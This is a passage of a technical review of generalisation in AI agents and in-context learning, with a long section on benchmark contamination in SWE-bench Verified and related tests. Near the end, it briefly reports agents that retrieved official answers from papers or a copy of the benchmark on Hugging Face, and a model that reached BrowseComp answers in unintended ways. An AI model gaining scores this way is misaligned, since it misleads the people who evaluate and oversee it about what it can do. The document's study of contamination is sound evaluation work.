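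Belcamino and colleagues limit their conclusion to one small model and two unseen domains. They add that ten training domains may be too few to teach planning in general, and that larger models might do better. The result also has limited implications for agents because the model writes its whole plan at once, whereas an agent sees the result of each action and can change course. The zero may also reflect a lack of improvement more than a loss of ability. Belcamino and colleagues found that the original model earned too little reward to start reinforcement learning from it directly, which suggests that it rarely wrote valid plans to begin with.

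### Prior knowledge, observations and actions

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why training in one environment fails to help in another. One is the model's prior knowledge. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how familiar different environments were to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among as it predicts a text. Each square on a Sokoban board has seven possible contents, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 7. The model's perplexity was 163.9 on Sokoban, compared with 6.0 on ALFWorld, which uses ordinary English.

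Reinforcement learning had different effects in the two kinds of environment. In Sokoban, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The agent became better at one way of playing and stopped trying others. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose. Chen and colleagues call Sokoban "unseen" because its text is unlike the pretraining data, although their agents did train in it.

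Training in other environments raised scores in TextCraft and BabyAI in all 16 combinations, while ALFWorld and SearchQA accounted for 10 of the 12 drops in score. Xi and colleagues also appeal to prior knowledge to explain this difference. They say that TextCraft and BabyAI need little background knowledge, whereas ALFWorld and SearchQA reject imprecise actions and give little feedback. But in their own list of properties, they describe TextCraft and ALFWorld as the same in all these respects. Something else must separate the two, perhaps the number of commands, three in TextCraft and more than a dozen in ALFWorld.

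The *observation format* is a second possible cause, and it is hard to separate from prior knowledge. When Chen and colleagues added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the Sokoban board, perplexity fell from 163.9 to 19.6 and the trained model's success rate rose from 25.6% to 52.7%. The puzzle was the same, so the original format had caused much of the difficulty. However, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with the coordinates.

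The third is the *action interface*, meaning the commands an environment accepts and any help it gives in choosing them. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, but WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues concluded from the agents' transcripts that the 7B model had come to depend on the list, which would explain why its score collapsed in WebShop. The other scores fit this explanation less well. TextCraft and ALFWorld provide no list either, yet the 7B model improved slightly in both, and the 3B model gained 13 points in WebShop after the same training. Training the 7B model in BabyAI without the list would show whether the explanation is right.

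Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, isolated the effect of the interface by changing only the names of the actions. The agent still received a full description of what each action did. AgentLM-14b, fine-tuned on demonstrations that included WebShop, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names and below 5 with either of two sets of new names. In some failures, fine-tuned agents kept issuing the old commands. Scores for models without this training mostly changed little, though GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when the names were meaningless symbols.

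Here too, the untrained baseline changes the interpretation. On ALFWorld with its original commands, fine-tuning on demonstrations raised the score of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 46 to 51. When the commands were renamed but the rooms and chores stayed the same, the untrained model averaged 49.5 and the fine-tuned model 37, so fine-tuning lowered the score by 12.5 points.

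## Models that learn a task from examples in the prompt

The agents in the previous section adapted to their training tasks by changing their weights, which were then kept fixed in new environments. A model that learns in context can still adapt to a new task, because its prompt includes examples of that task. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the prompt "berry, baya, apple, manzana, banana", which a language model should continue with "plátano". The prompt contains no instruction to translate into Spanish, so the model has to infer the task from two pairs of words.

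### Two training sets and three gaps

An in-context learner learns from both the tasks it was trained on and the examples in its prompt, and it can fail to generalise from either. For example, it may mistranslate a new word even after practising translation thousands of times, or it may fail at an unfamiliar kind of task despite having a dozen clear examples in its prompt.

Li and colleagues treat the whole model as a learning algorithm. Given a prompt $S$ with $m$ example pairs, the model in effect produces a prediction rule $f_S$ and applies it to the next input. Write $L_t$ for the expected loss on a fresh input from task $t$, averaged over the prompts that the task could produce. Three gaps follow. The *example gap* compares fresh examples of a task with the examples in the prompt:

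$$\text{gap}_{\text{example}} = L_t - \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f_S(x_i),y_i)\right]$$

When a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, the generalisation gap is the classical one from supervised learning, with the prompt as the training set. A model that copies answers from its prompt has zero loss on those examples, however badly it does on new ones.

The *task gap* compares fresh tasks with the $T$ training tasks, when both come from the same distribution $P$:

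$$\text{gap}_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}[L_t] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t$$

Both terms use fresh examples, so only the task is new. The *shift gap* replaces $P$ with a different distribution $Q$:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[L_t] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t$$

Subtracting the task gap from the shift gap leaves the cost of the change in distribution.

The main bound that Li and colleagues prove limits how far the model's expected loss on new prompts from the training tasks can exceed the lowest loss that any model of its kind could achieve. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/(nT)}$, where $C$ is the model's complexity, $n$ is the number of examples per task and $T$ is the number of training tasks. Quadrupling either $n$ or $T$ would halve the bound. The proof assumes that the model is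 stable, meaning that replacing one of the $m$ examples in a prompt changes the expected loss by at most a constant divided by $m$.

For unseen tasks, the corresponding bound on the task gap shrinks only as $T$ grows. More examples of the same tasks can make a model better at those tasks, but they provide no information about what other tasks look like.

### Two learners that agree on seen tasks

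Suppose a model has trained on only two tasks, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. Its prompt contains four noisy examples of $y = 0.5x$: (1, 0.6), (−1, −0.3), (2, 0.9) and (−2, −1.2). The model has to predict $y$ at $x = 3$, where the right answer is 1.5.

One possible learner chooses between its training tasks. The line $y = x$ has a total squared error of 2.5 on the four examples, and $y = -x$ has 22.9, so the learner picks $y = x$ and answers 3. Another learner has learned regression, the general method of fitting a line. The slope with the smallest squared error is $\sum x_iy_i / \sum x_i^2 = 5.1/10 = 0.51$, so this learner answers 1.53.

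The table shows what the two learners would answer at $x = 3$ for each of the three tasks, with the same inputs and noise in every prompt.

| Task in the prompt | Correct answer | Chooses a training task | Fits a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = x$ (seen) | 3 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| $y = -x$ (seen) | −3 | −3.00 | −2.97 |
| $y = 0.5x$ (unseen) | 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

Both learners do well on the seen tasks, where the one that fails on the new task is slightly more accurate. A longer prompt would not help that learner, because more examples of $y = 0.5x$ tend to favour $y = x$ over $y = -x$ even more strongly. The example gap would not reveal the problem either, since the learner's error is about as large on the examples in its prompt as on fresh ones.

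The model's error on a slope of 0.5 belongs to the task gap if the training slopes, 1 and −1, were two draws from a bell curve centred on zero, because 0.5 would be an ordinary third draw. If 1 and −1 were the only slopes possible, 0.5 lies outside the training distribution and the error belongs to the shift gap.

### The task-diversity threshold

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on linear functions. The models learned unseen functions from examples in the prompt about as well as least squares, the standard fitting method. But the training continually supplied new functions, so memorising individual ones would have helped little.

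Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, replaced the endless stream with a fixed list of $M$ tasks. Each task was a vector $w$ of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and each answer was $w^\top x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. A prompt held up to 16 examples. In the basic experiment, their main model, an eight-layer transformer, trained on 128 million prompts regardless of $M$. To measure the task gap, they tested it on fresh prompts from the training tasks and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

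They compared the model with two reference estimators. The first, dMMSE, is the best possible method if the training tasks are the only ones that exist. It averages the training vectors and gives each a weight that depends on how well it fits the $k$ examples in the prompt:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right)$$

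In the worked example, with the same noise variance, this formula favours $y = x$ over $y = -x$ by about $5\times10^{17}$ to 1. The second estimator, ridge regression, is the best possible method for the whole normal distribution of tasks:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold the prompt's inputs and answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with the coefficients shrunk slightly towards zero. In the worked example, it would change the slope from 0.51 to 0.50.

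With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like dMMSE, very well on seen tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it became more like ridge and did much better than dMMSE on new tasks. To find out whether this was a gradual change or a switch of method, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the training data while keeping the tasks fixed. More data made the model less like ridge when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, as expected from extra repetition, but more like ridge when there were 32,768 or more. They call the crossover, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the *task-diversity threshold*.

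The result above the threshold is surprising because training rewards low error on the listed tasks, and dMMSE has the lowest possible error on those. In the basic experiment, a model trained on 32,768 tasks saw about 3,900 prompts from each. It still departed from dMMSE, which led to a slightly higher training loss but better performance on new tasks.

The threshold depends on the set-up. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that model deeper or wider raised it. For regression problems with 16 and 32 dimensions, it rose to roughly $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks, about doubling each time the dimension doubled. Li and colleagues found that the number of tasks had to grow faster, with the square of the dimension, to keep the error on new tasks constant. Changing the model's size by a factor of up to 64 made little difference. The two results are compatible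 because the first concerns the point at which extra data starts to help and the second concerns a fixed level of error, but neither provides a general rule for how many tasks are enough.

### Why the threshold exists and whether it lasts

Later studies have found similar transitions in other settings. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirmed that the transition remains when the training tasks are structured, and that its location does not depend on the test tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared two types of learner and found that more varied training tasks narrowed the gap for both. One improved mainly on unseen tasks, while the other also became less accurate on its training tasks, much as the smaller network did in CoinRun.

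The best-developed explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied linear regression, a classification task and a game of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In all three, transformers mostly behaved like one of two ideal predictors: a memorising one that considers only the training tasks, or a generalising one that considers the whole distribution behind them. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but a description of the memorising predictor has to include every training task, so it grows with the length of the list. In simplified notation, the log-odds that a model memorises are

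$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta C(M)$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the model generalises. As $N$ grows, the first term can overtake the second, and the model starts to memorise. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the switch comes later. After fitting three constants, the researchers could predict the transformers' outputs in linear regression with an average $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit.

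This account challenges part of the original finding. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, longer training only brought the model closer to ridge regression, and that training the smaller model four times as long did not move its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models trained on many different urns still drifted slowly towards memorising. The urn game is a different task, so this does not directly refute the regression result, but it suggests that some thresholds reflect how far a model had got when training stopped.

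Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower threshold, the part of the network that memorises chains develops before the part that can generalise fully. Between the two, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. Above the upper threshold, it seems unable to store and retrieve individual chains reliably, so it should keep generalising however long it trains. The evidence for the upper threshold is that the generalising phase lengthens as the number of chains approaches a finite value, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the remaining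 distance.

The size of a task gap can depend on when during training it is measured. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows that with few tasks, the test loss rises during training while the training loss keeps falling, whereas with many tasks both fall. It proposes a *relative* gap, the test error minus the training error, divided by the training error, and puts the rough boundary between memorising and generalising at 5, where the test error is six times the training error. Like the ordinary gap, this ratio should be reported with the training and test errors.

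### Tasks outside the training distribution

A long list of training tasks can still leave out part of the range of possible tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues treated each regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed "pole", then tested it on directions at all angles up to the opposite pole.

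When the training region extended less than about 120° from the pole, models did well on new tasks inside it and worse outside it. With larger regions, they did almost equally well in every direction, including those they had never trained on. When the answers were noisy, this transition moved to about 135°. An ideal learner that assumed all tasks came from the training region could never generalise this way, because it could at best treat an outside task as the nearest task inside the region. The transformers generalised further because they had not fitted their training distribution perfectly.

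The untrained region is smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given pole, so a training region extending to 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and one extending to 135° contains more than 99%. Training therefore excluded few tasks, although the most distant was 60° from anything in training. A model trained on the half of all directions within 90° still had a clear shift gap.

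Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048, and found three outcomes.

Models trained on too few tasks did well only on those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could handle new tasks from that region but not from elsewhere. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide region did well everywhere. A small task gap therefore does not guarantee a small shift gap.

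### Agents that learn from their own attempts

The regression models receive correct examples. An agent in a new environment often has only a record of what it tried and what happened, and learning from such a record without changing the weights is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced an influential way to train for it:

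1. They trained a separate agent on each of many tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, and saved its whole history, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones.
2. They trained one transformer to predict the next action in these histories from a preceding stretch that covered several episodes.
3. They froze the transformer's weights and gave it a new task with an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards then filled the context as it played.

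The agents in the histories keep improving, so to predict the next action accurately, the transformer must predict slightly better behaviour than it has just read. When it does this repeatedly on a new task, its performance improves. A transformer trained only on expert play, which contains no improvement to imitate, failed to learn in most of the environments.

One test of the task gap used a dark room of 9 by 9 squares containing an invisible key and door. The possible positions make 6,561 tasks, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer became nearly optimal on a random sample of tasks, most of them unseen. In a simpler test, of the shift gap, the agent chose repeatedly among ten options. The odd-numbered options usually gave higher rewards in training, and the even-numbered ones usually did in the test, yet the transformer did nearly as well as the standard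 algorithm it had imitated.

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., 2026) applied a related method on a much larger scale. Its 928-million-parameter model learned to predict an expert's action from a shuffled set of past steps. The researchers trained it on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robotics, driving and the control of heating systems, and held out 46 other tasks. They scaled scores so that random actions earned 0% and the demonstrator 100%. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in the prompt, the model scored 102% on unseen driving tasks, 100% on unseen ControlGym tasks, and 92% and 78% in two domains involving energy use in buildings. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but worse on unseen tasks for robot arms and for pairs of robot hands.

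All 46 held-out tasks belong to the ten training domains. The model cannot act in a new domain, because each format of observations and actions needs its own trained input and output layers. Language models don't have this limitation, since they can read observations and write actions for any environment that someone can describe in text.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between games in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their method, ORBIT, gives a language model three attempts at the same task instance and keeps the earlier attempts in the prompt. The reward is the number of successes over all three, so a failed first attempt can still increase the reward if it gathers information that helps the model succeed later. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle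 and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table gives success rates on the third attempt.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's gains of 33 and 32 points are about ten times the average held-out gains that Xi and colleagues measured for agents trained in one environment, although the models, games and number of attempts all differ. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Training on the five games one attempt at a time produced more than two thirds of the gain in the maze but none in Mastermind, where the improvement came only from training across attempts.

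Lin and colleagues chose not to report scores on the training games, where success rates quickly approach the maximum, so their results give performance on unseen tasks but not the generalisation gap. They also note that they used only five training games and that the model's limited context allowed only three attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) supports the general finding. It reports that a similar method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% in Sokoban, 14% in Minesweeper and 19% in WebShop, and generalised better to harder and unseen tasks.

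An agent whose score rises from one attempt to the next is not necessarily learning from its rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six language models raw records of earlier attempts with their rewards, and tested them on four benchmarks. The models improved, but almost as much when the researchers reversed, randomised or removed the rewards. Even shuffled or corrupted records worked as well as real ones. In the dark room, however, an agent needs the reward to find the key and the door reliably, because nothing else shows where they are. Reversing the rewards in ORBIT's earlier attempts would show whether its agents learn from them. In one of ORBIT's maze transcripts, the agent recalls that a route failed and takes another, which hints at real learning.

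### From small trained models to large language models

The small experiments show that a transformer can learn a method that works on new tasks, and that its scores on seen tasks may not reveal whether it has. Both points should hold for large language models, which use the same kind of network. The numerical thresholds do not carry over. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because they had generated them, but they say it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure its diversity. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, so a large model might be more prone to memorising, but it also trains on far more varied material.

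Examples in a prompt seem to help language models most when they closely resemble the question. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) asked models to find hypotheses that explain a set of observations, and added eight worked examples to the prompt. Examples as complex as the question helped slightly more than simpler ones, which brought no significant improvement. This comparison tests generalisation from the prompt's examples to a harder one, but doesn't establish whether the models' training data included such problems.

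Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, argue on theoretical grounds that enough demonstrations can identify a task that pretraining covered, even when the instruction has an unfamiliar form. They also argue that a model may manage a task that pretraining did not cover by following a plan that divides it into familiar parts.

A model can learn a task from the examples in its prompt, or use them to identify a task it already learned in training. Four points on a line contain nearly all the information needed to estimate its slope, so a model can learn $y = 0.5x$ from its prompt. If the prompt instead gives two fruit names with their Spanish translations and asks for "banana", the model must have learned "plátano" in training, and the examples only indicate that a translation is wanted. Many everyday uses of demonstrations are more like the translation example. Because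 outsiders rarely know what a language model's pretraining data contained, a correct answer alone seldom shows how much the model learned from the prompt.

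## What "unseen" can mean when the training data is unknown

Outsiders cannot inspect the pretraining data of most language models, so they often cannot tell whether a model worked out a solution or remembered it. For example, a model could do either when fixing one bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a username with a line break at the end passed the check. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

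This is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works. An agent that types `\Z` may have understood the fault, or the published fix may have been in its model's training data.

Measuring a generalisation gap requires tasks the agent has seen and tasks it has not. Most leading developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot reliably sort tasks into these groups. Sorting would be hard even with the data, because a model may have been trained on the report of the username bug but not the fix, or only on other parts of Django. The measured gap therefore depends on how much exposure to a task counts as having seen it. Each of these claims can be disputed.

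### Sorting tasks without the training data

A rough sorting might seem good enough. Suppose an agent solves a share $s$ of the tasks it has seen and a share $u$ of those it has not. A researcher sorts the tasks by guesswork, so a fraction $q$ of the "unseen" group are really seen and a fraction $r$ of the "seen" group are really unseen. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how hard the tasks are, then

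$$\text{measured gap} = \big[(1-r)s + ru\big] - \big[(1-q)u + qs\big] = (1-q-r)(s-u)$$

An agent that solves 90% of seen tasks and 60% of unseen ones has a true gap of 30 points. If 40% of the supposedly unseen tasks had leaked into its training data, the measured gap would be 18 points. If both groups contained the same proportion of leaked tasks, the measured gap would be zero. Roughly sorting tasks into seen and unseen can detect a large gap, but it understates the gap by an unknown amount, so a small measured gap may mean only that the sorting failed.

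Some developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for test tasks. For other models, researchers can search the public web as a proxy. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes using a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to look for questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Contamination ranged from 1% to 47% across the benchmarks. Such a search misses private databases and material that developers commission from crowdworkers.

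Finding a question in the training data also does not show whether it affected a model's score. In the same study, models did significantly better on contaminated questions from the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

Researchers can use statistical tests to try to infer exposure from the model itself. Text from the training data is usually easier for a model to predict, so low perplexity can be a sign of exposure. But Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, point out that such tests need access to a model's internal values, which commercial developers do not provide. Researchers can instead compare the model's answer with the official one, but any correct answer will share some text with it. A model that had never seen the official fix for the username bug could still write an identical one.

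Asking a model to recite a solution gives clearer evidence, but only if the model succeeds. A model that recites an obscure fix word for word has almost certainly seen it before, but one that cannot may still have learned something useful from it, just as a student who saw the exam paper last week may have an advantage without remembering the wording.

A task's date is stronger evidence that a model hasn't seen it. If someone wrote the task after the model's training ended, neither the task nor its solution can have been in the training data. This guarantee may not hold for later models, which train on newer data. Even when a task is new, a model may be familiar with the material, since a bug reported in Django this morning is in code that the model has probably read. Private and newly written tasks may involve familiar material too.

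### How much exposure counts

A model could have met the username bug in several forms, and each would help it in a different way.

| What the model read in training | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| The fix | The exact lines to change |
| The bug report | The fault, but not the remedy |
| Other Django code | Where Django checks usernames |
| A general guide to Python | The difference between `$` and `\Z` |

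There is no obvious boundary between a seen bug and an unseen one. Nearly everyone would call the bug "seen" if the model had read the fix. Hardly anyone would call it that just because the model had read a guide to Python, since understanding `$` and `\Z` and applying that knowledge to new code is the kind of transfer that a test of generalisation should reward.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) measured degrees of exposure on SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each bug report into pieces and revealed them to a model with no access to the code, one round at a time, starting with the vaguest. After each round, they checked whether the model's answer contained specific information that was not in the prompt. They distinguished recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of the actual patch or its tests. For every model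 assessed, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

How much of the benchmark counts as seen therefore depends heavily on the criterion. The higher figure may include some good guesses, because a model trained on Django code could infer the file for the username bug even if that bug was not in its training data.

The gap also depends on the criterion for "unseen". Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 90% of the 20 tasks whose fix it can recall, 70% of the 50 where it knows the repository but not the fix, and 60% of the 30 from unfamiliar repositories.

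| A task counts as seen if the model knows | Score on seen tasks | Score on unseen tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix | 90.0% | 66.3% | 23.8 points |
| The repository | 75.7% | 60.0% | 15.7 points |

Both gaps are correct, and the agent's answers are the same in each row. Which criterion to use depends on the claim being made. Someone who suspects that remembered fixes are inflating a leaderboard should separate the tasks by whether the model knows the fix. A company that wants an agent for its own private code should look at the score on unfamiliar repositories. In either case, anyone reporting a gap needs to state the route, what information counts as exposure, and which version of the agent is under test.

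### Pretraining and SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified a standard test. In 2024, it had experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, with three engineers checking each task, and kept 500. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on those 500 tasks and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests in many of the hardest tasks and to models having trained on the solutions.

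After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check fixes for three.

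These flaws give a larger advantage to a model trained on the original fix, because it can meet requirements that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

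OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and could vary its questions over 15 turns, and a separate check looked for cases where it had revealed the answer. All three models reproduced either the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced the old pattern, the new pattern and the correct line numbers for the username bug when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many, or of how much the exposure had raised the scores.

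The two problems are hard to separate using scores alone. In May 2026, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, and described the benchmark as saturated but still a reliable proxy for coding ability. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed about 30. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 tasks are flawed, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of them. It may have remembered the unstated requirements or guessed them from each project's conventions.

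A lower estimate of the flaws would remove the puzzle. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid, which would allow a score in the low nineties without any recall. But they inspected only 40 difficult tasks by hand, while OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138. Import AI's main evidence is that most people its writer meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. This supports the view that coding ability has risen along with the scores, but it cannot show that a model would do as well on 500 bugs it had never seen.

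Liang and colleagues had already tested for recall more simply. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and a bug report, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time. On 245 issues from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy and PyTorch, no model named a correct file much more than half the time.

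The difference remained when Liang and colleagues excluded reports that contained file paths, which would make the question easy, or import statements. Some projects may also have more predictable file names than others, and the experiment cannot rule this out as an explanation. Accuracy was also slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks from the original SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of the popular subset, but OpenAI's engineers had selected that subset partly for clear descriptions, which would also make the right file easier to guess.

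Their tests of remembered code are harder to explain by guessing. In one, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the model to write them again, given the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also appeared in the official version (a token is a word or piece of a word). For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.9% on projects outside the benchmark. In another test, the model saw only the code just before each change, and Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. Many of the fixes are only a few lines long, so some of the matches could be accidental.

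Chen and colleagues disguised repositories to estimate how much familiarity with them helps a model. Their program rewrites the bug report, renames the project's files and functions, changes the order of definitions and rewrites the code near the bug without altering what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translates the agent's commands back into the original names so the agent can still run the code. With all the changes, the models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming lowered success rates more than any other single change.

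OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but the cases were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, when another audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra also notes that developers now attach warnings about memorisation to their own scores. For instance, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

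### Later training, web access and the prompt

An agent can learn about a task through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning as well as pretraining. This later training can make an environment familiar even if the developers hold back every test task. AgentLM-14b was trained on WebShop demonstrations, and it lost almost its entire score there when researchers renamed the commands. For that model, a new shopping request in WebShop would be an unseen task in a seen environment.

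Outsiders know little about how much of this training commercial models receive. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that developers sometimes train models "to the benchmark", which they compare to teaching a student for a particular exam. Such training need not include the test tasks. Practice on thousands of similar bug reports would make a model very familiar with the format and the usual kinds of repair, but each SWE-bench task would still count as unseen if the criterion is whether the model has seen its fix.

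An agent with a web browser can also find the solution during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used language models to search agents' records, including those from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. In eight cases, an agent had found the official answer in a research paper or in a copy of the benchmark on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The final scores do not distinguish these answers from answers the agents worked out themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached some answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research.

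Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divided exposure during a test into three degrees. In the mildest, a search returns links to sites associated with the benchmark. In the second, the agent finds a page that contains the question or its source but not the answer, and in the third it finds a page with both. They mostly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent built on an open model, as it answered medical questions. The agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions. After finding an answer, it was usually right, with 97.5% accuracy on one large group of such questions.

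Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from a very hard exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious links. But it found the actual answer to only three questions, which could add at most two percentage points. The rest of the difference may reflect easier questions, partial hints or chance. On another benchmark, MedQA, the agent did worse on the questions with suspicious links, which casts doubt on the assumption that questions with and without such links were equally hard.

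The person who writes the prompt may know the test tasks even if the model was not trained on them. TAU-bench includes simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, and its official code came with an agent whose prompt contained worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that some of these examples were tasks from the benchmark. By then they had paid for the full evaluation, and they had to discard the agent's results. Checking the model's training data would not have revealed the leak, because it was in the agent's prompt. A stronger language model that writes the prompt can leak information about a benchmark in the same way.

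### The same task for an older and a newer model

A task can also change from unseen to seen while its wording stays the same. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training language models. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method devised by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

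GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to, so although it had not seen SDPO, it had seen other work on the same problem.

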